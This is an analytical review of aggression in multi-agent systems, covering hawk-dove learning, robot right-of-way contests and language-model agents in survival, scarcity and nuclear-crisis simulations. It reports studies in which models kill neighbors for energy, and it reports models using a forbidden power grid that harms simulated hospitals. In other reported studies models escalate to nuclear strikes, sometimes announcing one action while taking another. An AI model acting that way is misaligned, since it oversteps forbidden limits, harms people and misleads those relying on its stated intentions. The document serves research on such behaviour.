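The learning strategies that were hardest to displace played hawk in every round at first and became less aggressive only if they kept losing. After a limited period of fighting, a pair of opponents usually settled into a stable relationship in which fights were rare. The fighting period lasted longer when the evidence about how to behave was less clear, much as contests in the sequential assessment game last longest between evenly matched rivals.

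A single early defeat can mislead an animal. If losing carries a penalty of 0.6, fighting a hawk is better than yielding only if the chance of winning is above 40%. An animal that starts with an estimate of 50% falls to 33% after one loss, so it would start yielding. But an animal strong enough to win 70% of its fights loses the first one 30% of the time. If it yields from then on, it learns nothing more about its strength and keeps missing prizes it could have won.

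Starting with too much confidence reduces this risk. An animal that behaves as if it had already won four extra fights would need seven defeats in a row before its estimated chance of winning fell below 40%. An animal that wins 70% of its fights would almost never lose that many in a row, but a very weak one would go through several hopeless fights. In the simulations, moderate overconfidence generally did better than starting with an estimate of 50%, but too much did worse when the cost of losing was 1.2. *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* explains that early fights can be worthwhile because an animal that wrongly accepts a subordinate position loses all the later prizes too, which makes accurate information about its strength very valuable.

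When rivals retaliate, even the first fight can do more harm than good. A strategy called Grim plays dove until its rival plays hawk, and then plays hawk forever. Hall and colleagues found that learners did badly in a population of Grim players, because their first test of strength started a permanent conflict. Most learners would have done better if they had never found out which animal was stronger.

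When animals already knew who was stronger, stable sharing required that they be similar in strength and that fights do them little harm. In most other cases, the stronger animal took the prize and the weaker one gave way. Less harmful fights therefore did not always lead to more fighting, because for some evenly matched pairs they protected sharing by making the threat to fight back believable.

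### Unequal roles from an equal start

In *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents whose paths crossed on a 64-by-64 grid. Each received a reward for reaching the opposite side, a small penalty for every step and a large penalty for a collision, which ended the episode. Their starting positions were symmetric, and they used Q-learning with neural networks, as in Gathering.

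The two agents learned to share the inconvenience unequally. Whichever happened to find the reward first went straight to its target, and the other learned to step aside when they met head-on or wait when their paths crossed at right angles.

The hawk-dove game explains why this arrangement lasts. Going straight is best if the other agent gives way, but giving way is better than colliding, so neither agent can gain by changing its behavior alone. The game has two such outcomes, one with each agent as the hawk, and early luck decides which one occurs. Discount factors and network sizes affected how aggressive agents became in Gathering, but here one agent can become the hawk even if the two don't differ in either.

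Giving way was also safe, since it delayed the second agent only briefly. It is not safe in Gathering, which may be why agents there did not settle into these roles.

Reddi and Vinnicombe did not vary the collision penalty, so their experiment can't show how large it must be before one agent gives way. They also don't report how many times they repeated the training. Repetition matters when early events have lasting effects, because an agent that looks aggressive in one run may yield in the next.

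### Robots that push for right of way

Robots face a similar problem when they block each other in narrow corridors. In 2000 Richard Vaughan and colleagues proposed settling these conflicts with a display of aggression modeled on animal contests. The designers programmed this behavior, so it shows what robots can gain from a display but not whether agents would learn to use one. Zhang and Vaughan later reported that such contests reduced interference and improved the performance of a team of transport robots.

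*Cost, Precision, and Task Structure in Aggression-based Arbitration for Minimalist Robot Cooperation* (Mitra and Shell, 2012) tested when the displays were worthwhile. Two robots, each 33 cm wide, traveled in opposite directions through a corridor about 53 cm wide. When they bumped into each other, each backed up and then drove forward again. A robot that had already come a long way backed up only a little, so it gradually pushed the other out. This usually gave the right of way to the robot that would have lost more by turning back.

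Displays worked well when the robots met near one end of the corridor, because one had much further to retreat than the other and a few bumps were enough to decide the winner. When they met near the middle, they bumped for a long time, and small errors in their movements could decide the winner. This got worse in longer corridors. A fixed rule that one robot always gives way was then better, even though it sometimes sent back the wrong robot. Vaughan's group had already found a case in which choosing the level of aggression by a rule was no better than choosing it at random.

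The fixed rule took little effort to apply but could be very unfair. In one simulation with a 30-meter corridor, the subordinate robot completed no trips in 20,000 seconds, while the dominant robot completed more than 15. When the robots used displays instead, they each completed about the same number of trips. In another simulation, displays doubled the subordinate robot's trips compared with the fixed rule and reduced the dominant robot's only slightly.

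Mitra and Shell also shortened displays by having a robot check whether it was gaining or losing ground and leave if it was losing. After a single check, the robot's prediction matched the result of a full contest about 90% of the time, and more checks made it more accurate. A weaker animal does something similar when it retreats after losing the first few exchanges.

### Have learning agents invented displays?

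Learning agents did not invent a display in any of these experiments. Leimar and Bshary built both aggression and submission into their model, and the robots' pushing was programmed. The agents that learned to avoid each other came closest to peaceful settlement, but the one that went straight only gave the other a reason to move, without showing that it was stronger.

Agents can also settle a dispute by a convention unrelated to strength. *Tragedy of the commune*, for example, considers players that play hawk when they are first and dove when they are second. A display in the biological sense, by contrast, is a harmless action that shows a rival how a fight would go and that the rival responds to.

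Displays of strength may be hard to learn from scratch. An agent gains nothing by displaying until its rivals respond, and they have no reason to respond until displays indicate strength. Random exploration would have to produce both displaying and responding at about the same time. Agents in games like Gathering also differ little in strength, so they have little to display.

A fairer test would give agents different, hidden strengths and a harmless action that strong agents can perform better than weak ones. If agents began to use this action before fights and weaker rivals left when they saw it, that would be good evidence of a learned display. Researchers could then hide the action from rivals. If the display had been replacing fights, fights should become more common again.

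## Language-model agents in scarcity and crisis simulations

An agent in Gathering attacks because earlier attacks brought it more apples. Researchers can also build agents from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They describe a situation in a written prompt and ask the model to choose an action. The model's network normally doesn't change during the game, and the model may attack on its first turn, before it has gained or lost anything by attacking.

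A language-model agent usually reads in its prompt what it will lose by doing harm. If the prompt says that the agent loses 10 points for an attack, the only consequence for the model is a lower number in the next prompt. Its response depends on the texts it learned from, later safety training that rewarded answers people judged helpful and harmless, and any reasoning it writes out before choosing.

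A language-model agent's behavior can change even when the best choice stays the same. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), researchers multiplied all the payoffs in a repeated prisoner's dilemma by the same number. This doesn't change which action pays best, but agents incurred the highest total penalties when the stakes were smallest, and the model Mistral Large defected more often as the payoffs rose.

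### Attacks in a world without food

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* placed agents on a 30 × 30 grid. Moving uses 2 units of energy and staying still uses 1. Food provides 50 units, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. An agent can give energy to a neighbor, or attack a neighbor, which kills it and transfers its energy to the attacker. The prompt sets no goal and mentions no energy cost or chance of failure for attacking. An agent can also attack and move in the same step, so the attacker's cost, k, is zero given what the agent is told.

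The best-known result comes from trials in which two agents stood side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food available. In a second version, the researchers added one sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

| Model | Attacked | Shared energy | Attacked in the "game" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
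| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All these percentages are multiples of one sixth, which suggests six trials per model. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, and its true rate could plausibly be between about 44% and 97%.

An agent that stays still can live for 20 steps on its own energy, or about 40 if it kills its neighbor at once. A reinforcement learner that earned a point for every step alive should learn to attack every time. Five of the eight models never attacked, and the game's costs don't explain their restraint. With the added sentence, GPT-4o attacked in one trial instead of five, although the costs were unchanged. The researchers take this as a sign that its aggression reflects a genuine survival instinct. But there were few trials and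 the sentence didn't affect Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the result is better evidence that wording matters.

These trials also can't show how scarcity affects attacks, because they had only one level of food. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times in a separate simulation where food was available. But that simulation had up to 60 agents and 1,000 steps, and its agents differed from the starving pairs in much more than food supply. The researchers also associate aggression with larger models, although GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in the starvation trials.

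Another of their experiments varied the stated danger of following an instruction, not of attacking. Agents were told to fetch a treasure. In some trials the route was safe, and in others it crossed poison that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku always complied when the route was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisoned. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied in both cases. Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked its starving neighbor, so a model that avoids its own death won't necessarily kill to survive longer.

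### Harm without need

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, vary scarcity. Four copies of the same model try to survive for 13 turns, each using 1 unit of power per turn. They can draw up to 5 units at a time from a shared battery, or take 10 from a power grid. The prompt warns that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, that using it directly harms people, and that it is forbidden. An agent that uses it anyway loses only the time it takes to reach the grid. The agent is therefore told about the victim's damage, d, but is not penalized for causing it.

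When power was scarce, all four agents could survive if each took 2.5 units from the battery. In the medium and high settings, they started with enough power to survive without taking any. The researchers ran 570 simulations with 11 models and found three broad patterns. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never used the grid, even when power was scarce. Other models used it heavily regardless of supply. Nearly half of the models took substantially more harmful actions under scarcity. Some models, including o4-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used the grid often and also responded to scarcity.

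Some groups tapped the grid far more than they needed to survive, up to 36 times in one simulation even when power was abundant. That many taps would bring in 360 units, while four agents need only 52 to survive all 13 turns. Restraint toward people didn't lead agents to cooperate with one another. Agents almost never transferred power, and those that behaved ethically survived only half the time, although sharing could have saved them all.

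The researchers then gave agents a simulated sense of guilt. After an agent used the grid, its guilt score rose, and once the score passed a threshold, the next prompt described the agent's guilt. A similar message described satisfaction after cooperation. These messages reduced harmful actions by up to 54%, although they took no power from the agent. Cooperation rose by more than 1,000%, but it started near zero.

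### Changing the stated cost

In other experiments, researchers tell agents that harmful acts will have consequences for them. In *Law in Silico* (2025), language models played citizens who decided whether to commit crimes. Simulated crime rose sharply when the models were told that people rarely get in trouble, and fell as the stated punishment became more severe. When the models were told that serious consequences were likely, no agent committed a crime in any of the three scenarios. This looks like deterrence, but the models may also have inferred from the warning which answer people expect.

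Punishment by other agents worked less well in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). When players could punish one another, people contributed about 12 tokens more to the group in the last round than without punishment, while language-model agents contributed 0.25 to 2.32 tokens less. The agents showed little sign of retaliation, since how much punishment an agent received had almost no relation to how much it handed out in the next round.

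In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested how agents respond to greater harm to a victim. Five agents share a fishery, and each needs seven fish per round. In the harshest version, the fishery's sustainable yield falls to 28 fish, enough for only four agents. The agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. A law can permanently expel a member.

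To study the votes, Rehm presented one expulsion law to eight models in 5,760 ballots, varying how scarce fish were, whether the law expelled the voter or another agent, and which short note appeared. A note saying that the expelled agent would die reduced support for the law. In Gathering, by contrast, agents attacked more when victims were removed for longer, because the attacker also got more apples. Rehm's note increased the harm to the victim but not the voters' gain, so it could influence only a voter that gave some weight to harm to others, or at least answered as if it did.

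A note requiring due process (a fair procedure before expulsion) reduced support even more than the note about death. Support also depended on how the harm was presented. In another test, an expulsion law passed 8% of the time when a preview showed the victim's name, and 55% when the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Showing voters the law's full source code did not close this gap. When agents voted on laws they had written, seven of the eight models were less likely to approve a law that would expel them than one that would expel someone else. Qwen 3.5 122B approved 3% of the former and 85% of the latter.

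In full games with plentiful fish, 75% of the groups that made their own laws lasted 12 rounds without a member starving. In the harshest version, agents usually voted down expulsions, and only 2.5% of groups succeeded. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised that rate to 27.5% and almost ended proposals to expel anyone. Letting the models reason longer also raised the rate from 2.5% to 27.5%, but all 11 successful groups had expelled members, so more reasoning led to more expulsions when they helped the rest survive.

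An attack can also use up something the agent needs later in the game. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a sustainability game in which players build industry and military forces. A successful attacker loses as many military units as the defender had, and can then take up to one industrial unit for each military unit it has left. An attacker with five military units loses two against a defender with two and can take three industrial units, but against a defender with four it loses four and can take only one. If both kinds of unit are equally valuable, an attack produces a net gain only when the attacker has more than twice the defender's forces.

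Bhandary and colleagues varied what agents knew and could say to one another. Agents that could see their neighbors' status attacked more often, perhaps because they could find weak targets. More players also survived alongside one another, and the shared environment lasted longer. The experiments did not vary how many forces fighting used up, so they don't show how that would affect attacks. *Law in Silico* raised the offender's stated loss in steps, but that loss was a legal punishment, not something the harmful act used up.

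### A simulated nuclear crisis

The most widely discussed of these simulations, from Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states, with no competition for food. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. The models saw only descriptions of the options, but the simulation gave each one a number:

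| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to symbolic restraint |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven steps from diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war |
| 125 to 350 | Nuclear signals, deployments, tests and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Nuclear strikes short of all-out war |
| 850 and 950 | Threats to destroy cities and a final warning |
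| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centers |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with smaller nuclear weapons on military targets, in 95% of games (20 of 21). The exception was GPT-5.2 playing against itself. The figure counts every action at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950. Payne mentions three cases in which a state threatened a strategic strike before either side had used a nuclear weapon, so the figure may slightly overstate actual use.

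All-out nuclear war, the action numbered 1,000, happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose less severe actions, numbered 725 and 950, and a rule that simulated accidents raised them to 1,000. Claude threatened cities in 64% of its games but never went further.

The 95% is also a share of games, and each game gave the models many chances to escalate. They made about 650 choices in all. One of Payne's tables lists 28 choices at 450 or above, excluding those on the last turn of a game. Even if both players had made such a choice on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices.

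No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for 6.9% of choices. Payne suggests that the models may have learned to escalate but not to give in, or may have judged any concession too damaging to their reputation.

The rules are a simpler explanation. On each turn, the side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points won the game. A concession therefore lost territory unless the opponent conceded at least as much. A nuclear exchange destroyed forces on both sides. If both chose a tactical strike, each lost about 23% of its conventional forces that turn. But civilian deaths did not count toward victory, and territory decided the winner unless one side surrendered or both chose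 all-out war.

Nuclear moves also seldom made the opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of the 268 actions at 125 or above. Under the game's rules, a state that answered a nuclear threat with restraint lost territory, so threatened players had a reason to respond in kind.

### Deadlines and short futures

Nine of the games had no deadline in the scenario, although they ended after 40 turns at most. In the other 12, the scenario set a limit of 12 to 20 turns, and territory decided the winner when time ran out. GPT-5.2 reached 450 or above in only one of its six games without a deadline, but in all eight with a deadline.

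| Model | Mean action, no deadline | Mean action, deadline | Games won, no deadline | Games won, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 0% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 25% | 38% |

Claude and Gemini hardly changed their average level of escalation, so the deadline effect comes almost entirely from GPT-5.2. Payne suggests that safety training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation, but not strongly enough to stop it from escalating when it faced certain defeat. He had no access to the model's training, so he could not test this.

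The result resembles the prediction that animals fight most dangerously when they have little future to lose. In Enquist and Leimar's terms, a state that is behind on the last turn has a Vo of almost zero because it has no more turns in which to recover. GPT-5.2 gave this reason when it was behind on the last turn of a contest over minerals. It wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but the alternative was "certain strategic defeat", then ordered a tactical strike and won.

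But the deadline games also had different stories. In one prompt, hesitation would bring total annihilation and "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, defeat would destroy the regime and all options had to be considered. These prompts raised the stakes and encouraged nuclear use as well as shortening the game. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario.

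Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, varied only what the agents knew about the length of the game. In each period, two agents choose to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking a peaceful rival, mutual peace, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. Every game lasted at most ten periods, but only some agents knew this. Four models each played 20 games per version.

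When the agents didn't know how long the game would last, 65% of games ended in an attack, compared with all 80 games when they knew it would last ten periods. The model Chupilkin calls Sonnet went from no attacks in 20 games to an attack in every game. This is stronger evidence than Payne's that a known end makes language-model agents more aggressive.

The timing doesn't fit the biological prediction as well. An animal should fight more dangerously near the end of its life, but 60 of the 80 games with a known length ended in the first period. Some models explained this by reasoning backward from the last period. In the tenth period, an attacker has no later periods of peace to lose, so both sides should attack. An attacker in the ninth period then has no later peace to lose either, and the same argument applies back to the first. Half of Payne's deadline games ended within two turns of the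 deadline, which is closer to the biological pattern.

Chupilkin also found that adding a third agent raised the share of games ending in an attack to 81%, partly because any one of the three could attack. Letting two agents exchange messages lowered that share to 43%, even though their promises were not binding.

Other nuclear simulations cast doubt on whether desperation is what matters. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, Leo Keay describes hundreds of runs of more detailed scenarios, including a war over Taiwan in 2030. States tended to use nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war but before their survival was at risk, and this use usually remained limited. If Keay is right, a model may escalate because the prize is large, even when its state still has a future to lose.

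### How much do the scenarios explain?

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, who both study wargames, object to using games between language models to predict how people would behave. They argue that a wargame is a way to study human judgment under pressure, so games between language models provide data only about language models. They find the models' escalation unsurprising because published writing on nuclear strategy discusses threats and resolve far more than compromise or how to accept defeat, and, to deter others, governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons. Models learn from these texts and much less from the private discussions in which officials express doubts.

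Keay likewise thinks abstract scenarios like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. Payne's rules and prompts reward winning territory, and no one in the game suffers the deaths and injuries a nuclear strike would cause. A model that treats the exercise as a game to win would escalate under these rules even if it would advise restraint in a real crisis.

These objections count heavily against treating the 95% figure as a forecast of war, but less against Payne's claims about the models themselves, which Panda and Reddie accept as a legitimate subject. The rules don't force every model to escalate. When GPT-5.2 played itself in a scenario about keeping allies, neither side went beyond nuclear signaling in 40 turns, while a game between Claude and Gemini in the same scenario reached threats against cities. Because the rules were identical, the difference must come partly from the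 models. The absence of concessions is harder to interpret because all three models shared it and the rules put a side that conceded at a disadvantage. A version in which each nuclear strike reduced the attacker's chance of victory would show whether a penalty within the game restrains the models.

Later evidence suggests that the format matters a great deal. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, wrote 76 crisis scenarios and asked eight models to recommend one of five responses. The scenarios had no opponent and no winner. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer version of Payne's Claude model, never did. Both studies tested GPT-5.2, so a change of model can't explain the difference in its results. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% of answers depending on the model.

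Jensen and colleagues also tested the effect of desperation by adding sentences saying that the crisis endangered the state's survival and that a nuclear strike was a possible response. These sentences raised the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or strike by at most about 8 percentage points, and the increase was significant for only three models. The country being advised had a larger effect. The share averaged 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States.

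Some of this variation may reflect real differences between countries' policies, but that doesn't explain all the instability in the answers. When a model answered the same crisis prompt five times, all five answers agreed in only 43% of cases. Jensen and colleagues also cite a finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) examines this effect. The language of a prompt doesn't change the cost of a nuclear strike, so a model whose advice depends on the language is responding to something other than the cost of harm. All of Payne's games were in English, so they didn't test for this effect.

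## Setting the cost of harm in a training environment

A designer who trains agents by reward can set the cost of harm directly, because the environment's program determines what each attack does and how many points it brings. In Gathering, for example, Leibo and colleagues chose how long a tagged rival stays out of the game. A designer who wants less fighting can fine attackers, or change the rules so that a smaller fine is enough.

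We can compare these options using the extended hawk-dove game. A peaceful population stays peaceful if an attack costs the attacker more than V/2 + g, and a war ends if an attack costs the attacker more than (V + g − C)/2 + d. With the earlier values (V = 10, g = 6, C = d = 20), these thresholds are 11 and 18. The table shows the average fine per attack that the designer would still need after each change to the rules. The figures illustrate the model and do not come from an experiment.

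| Change to the rules | Average fine that keeps the peace | Average fine that ends a war |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 18 |
| Every attack costs the attacker 5 points in damage | 6 | 13 |
| Attacks are half as strong (g = 3, C = d = 10) | 8 | 11.5 |
| Yielding to an attacker costs 13 instead of 20 | 11 | 11 |
| Removing a rival brings no gain (g = 0) | 5 | 15 |
| Safer yielding and no removal gain | 5 | 8 |

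### Changing what an attack does

Recoil, meaning damage that an attack does to the attacker, works like a fine on every attack, with no risk of penalizing an agent that didn't attack. Like a fine, though, it also penalizes agents that retaliate.

Weaker attacks lower both thresholds, because they reduce the attacker's gain and make yielding less harmful. This fits what happened when Bejjani and colleagues halved the strength of attacks, which then became much rarer. The area of an attack probably matters too. In their environment, a full-strength attack kills every agent in a 3 × 3 block in front of the attacker, so one attack in a crowd can leave several victims' food to eat. Limiting attacks to a single square should reduce the gain from attacking a crowd.

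A cooldown is a period after an attack when the attacker can't attack again. In the earlier Gathering example, an attack took 10 steps of chasing and aiming and removed the rival for 25, so an agent that attacks continually keeps its rival out 71% of the time. If it has to wait 100 steps between hits, that falls to 25%, and the returning rival has 75 steps in which to hit an agent that can't attack. Each attack still brings a net gain of 0.75 apples, so the cooldown removes the reason to attack only if rivals learn to hit back during those 75 steps.

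Limited ammunition caps the total harm. If 12 agents have three shots each, they can't land more than 36 hits in an episode. Firing a shot also means giving up a later one, which discourages attacks over small prizes. Unused shots lose their value near the end of an episode, so agents may then fire whatever they have left. Few if any experiments seem to have varied recoil, cooldowns or ammunition separately, so these effects are predictions.

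### Safer yielding, smaller prizes and visible strength

A designer can make yielding safer by returning a tagged agent to the game sooner if it had not fired. This makes a war easier to end, because an agent risks less by stopping first, but it doesn't lower the fine that keeps the peace. Immunity for agents that retreat would have a similar effect, but it should end when the agent goes back to the disputed food. Otherwise agents could yield just to collect apples safely.

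To reduce what an agent gains by removing a rival, the environment could hold back the apples the absent agent would have eaten until it returns. Each point taken off g lowers the fine needed to keep the peace by one point, but the fine needed to end a war by only half a point, because an attacker in a war wins only half its fights. The held-back apples go unused in the meantime, and if the environment gives the returning agent more than it missed, agents have a reason to get themselves tagged.

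Showing agents how strong their rivals are could make a war easier to end without changing any payoff. Suppose an agent in a war wins each fight with probability w. Fighting gives it an expected payoff of 16w − 20(1 − w) minus the average fine, and yielding gives it −20, so it keeps fighting while the average fine is below 36w. If the weaker of two rivals wins 20% of the time, it yields once the average fine exceeds 7.2. The stronger agent then faces a rival that doesn't fight, and attacking that rival is worthwhile only if the fine is below 11.

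A fine just above 11 therefore ends a war if the agents know which of them is stronger and the stronger one wins more than about 69% of fights. If neither agent can tell which is stronger, both act as if their chances were even, and the fine has to exceed 18. Displaying each agent's health or weapons would be an easy way to provide this information, but it wouldn't help evenly matched rivals.

Information can also make attacks deadlier, as it did for the sighted agents in Bejjani and colleagues' experiment. Sighted agents may also have learned to avoid each other, since they almost never formed the clusters that blind agents sometimes did. They could see where other agents were but not how strong those agents were, so the experiment doesn't test whether weaker agents would yield.

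### How large a fine has to be

The effect of a fine depends on how reliably the environment detects attacks. Let F be the fine, q the probability that an attacker receives it, and f the probability that an agent that did not attack receives it by mistake. An attacker loses qF on average and a peaceful agent loses fF, so the fine makes attacking more costly than holding back by

(q − f)F

For an attack to cost more than 11 points, the fine F must exceed 11/(q − f), where q is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. With q = 0.1 and f = 0, the fine must exceed 110. False alarms raise the required fine and also take reward from peaceful agents, which would otherwise average 5 points per contest.

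| Detection, q | False alarms, f | Fine must exceed | Average loss to a peaceful agent at that fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 122 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.03 | 157 | 4.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 220 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 24 | 1.2 |

The loss to peaceful agents depends only on the ratio of q to f. Detecting five times as many attacks allows a fine one fifth as large, but if false alarms also increase fivefold, peaceful agents lose as much as before.

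In a simple grid world the program registers every hit, so q is 1, f is 0, and a fine just above 11 is enough. Harm is hard to detect when it isn't a single recognizable event, such as when one agent keeps blocking another's path. It is also hard to detect when a second model has to judge what happened.

Rare, large fines are also hard to learn from. If the environment detects one attack in ten, about one agent in eight will attack 20 times without being fined. Smaller fines with better detection can impose the same average penalty per attack, and agents can learn from them sooner.

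If agents learned from fines on others, they would need fewer fines themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *NormGym* with language models that entered simulated places such as a café or a clothing store. Each place had a hidden, arbitrary rule, such as which door to leave by, and a red X marked any agent that broke it. After 200 steps of learning, the best model completed its task without breaking the rule in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behavior after being sanctioned, but they struggled to infer the rule from what happened to others. A public fine may therefore deter mainly the agent that receives it.

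### Fines that are too small or too late

A fine below the threshold lowers the rewards of agents at war but leaves attacking as their best choice, so the fighting continues. If the penalty is recoil or used-up supplies, the agents lose resources as well as points.

A fine introduced after fighting has become common must be larger, because yielding is also risky for an agent surrounded by attackers. With q = 0.1 and no false alarms, the fine must exceed 180 to stop the fighting, compared with 110 to prevent it. Once the fighting has stopped, the designer can lower the fine, as long as it stays above 110.

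Experiments with punishment among learning agents show similar patterns. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbors. Cooperators punished defecting neighbors with 20% probability. Without punishment, about 47% of players cooperated. When the punisher lost 0.4 points per punishment, cooperation fell to almost zero if the target lost 0.62 points, but rose to a high level if the target lost 0.63.

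Weak punishment was thus worse than none, partly because cooperators in this game gave up some of their own reward to fund it, so players learned to defect to avoid that loss. A fine from the environment doesn't create this incentive.

The researchers also raised the punisher's cost from 0 to 1 and then lowered it again, while the target always lost 1 point. Over part of this range, cooperation at a given cost depended on whether the cost was rising or falling. The extended game predicts the same kind of dependence on history between 11 and 18.

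### Capping harm instead of pricing it

A designer may know how much harm is acceptable without knowing what fine would achieve it. Constrained reinforcement learning starts from the acceptable amount. The agents maximize their expected reward subject to a cap on expected harm, and the training program adjusts the penalty to meet the cap. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, give the standard form, in which agents learn from

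reward − λ × harm

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of harm, and after each round of training it changes by the rule

new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (average harm − cap))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. The multiplier rises while harm exceeds the cap and falls once harm is below it, but never drops below zero.

Suppose the cap is 1 hit per episode, agents at war land 6, and η is 0.1. The multiplier rises by 0.5 per update and passes 18 after about 36 updates. If the agents then stop attacking, it falls by 0.1 per update and drops below 11 after about 70 more. Attacking becomes profitable again, and if a full war returns before the multiplier recovers, the multiplier has to climb back to 18 to end it. The rule reaches a sufficient penalty without the designer having to calculate it, but it can produce repeated outbreaks of fighting. Lowering the multiplier in smaller steps would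 make these outbreaks rarer.

A cap on average harm also permits rare disasters. Ninety-nine peaceful episodes and one with 100 deaths average 1 death per episode, which meets a cap of 1. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions two kinds of limit that address this. A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation. A limit on conditional value-at-risk caps the average harm in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of episodes. In this example, that average is 100 deaths.

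With several agents, the designer also has to choose which ones to penalize. Suppose the training program fines both agents in a pair whenever either attacks. An agent whose rival is attacking then receives the fine whether or not it attacks too, so q equals f and the fine gives it no reason to stop.

Zheng and colleagues found a related problem in a task where three robots push a shared package around obstacles. Penalizing all three equally for a collision gave them conflicting corrections and left them deadlocked. Zheng's method instead divides the penalty in proportion to how strongly each robot's actions affected the collision. The table shows results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs.

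| Training method | Reached the goal | Avoided collisions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO, which restricts each policy update | 0% | 9.1% | 0% |
| MAPPO-L, which uses multipliers | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
| SafeDiSTL, which divides the blame | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-L avoided more collisions than training on reward alone, but was no better at reaching the goal safely. With three obstacles, even SafeDiSTL reached the goal safely in only 3.5% of trials. SafeDiSTL did better in a traffic task, where agents had to keep a central area from overloading. Its agents completed 71% as many trips as agents without a constraint, compared with 48% and 42% for the two older constrained methods. All three methods reduced overload by similar amounts.

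*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each agent its own multiplier, which the program updates after every episode based on the harm that agent observed. The agents still act on the average of all the multipliers, so an agent that causes more harm isn't penalized at a higher rate than the others. In SafeDiSTL's tasks, the agents also shared a single reward, so none of them gained by harming another. The results show that dividing blame well among agents matters, but they don't show that a cap on harm would stop agents that gain from attacking.

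### Agents that withdraw

An agent can avoid a penalty by doing nothing. In the extended game, peaceful agents average 5 points per contest before any false alarms. If the false-alarm rate is more than about 31% of the detection rate, a fine large enough to prevent attacks takes more than those 5 points from a peaceful agent. That agent would then do better to avoid other agents entirely. Attacks would fall to zero, so a designer who tracked only attacks would think the fine had worked.

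When Li and colleagues changed the reward to penalize breaking the hidden rule, task success fell from at least 98% to between 11% and 16%. Agents finished the task without breaking the rule in only 8% to 13% of episodes. The penalty thus prevented far more task completions than it produced lawful ones.

*MiniHedgemony* reports that penalties also made agents passive in a simplified military planning game, which Wang and Soatto built for a Stanford course. Two players allocated limited resources over 20 turns. When the researchers penalized actions or increased the penalty for losses, both sides often learned to preserve their scores, and many games timed out. This isn't a clean test of a penalty for harm, because the action penalty also covered actions other than attacks and training became unstable. Wang and Soatto suggest that the game already rewarded caution and that the extra penalties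 rewarded it again.

*RLVP* (2026) calls this problem the "inaction trap" and recommends always keeping a reward for completing the task. Task success fell to zero in every run that used a penalty alone. The paper also recommends rewarding agents for the required behavior, because a penalty indicates only what to avoid. Without this reward, agents learned compliant behavior more slowly and less reliably. In a foraging game, a designer could reward agents for collecting food near others without attacking them, and measure how much they collect as well as how often they fight.

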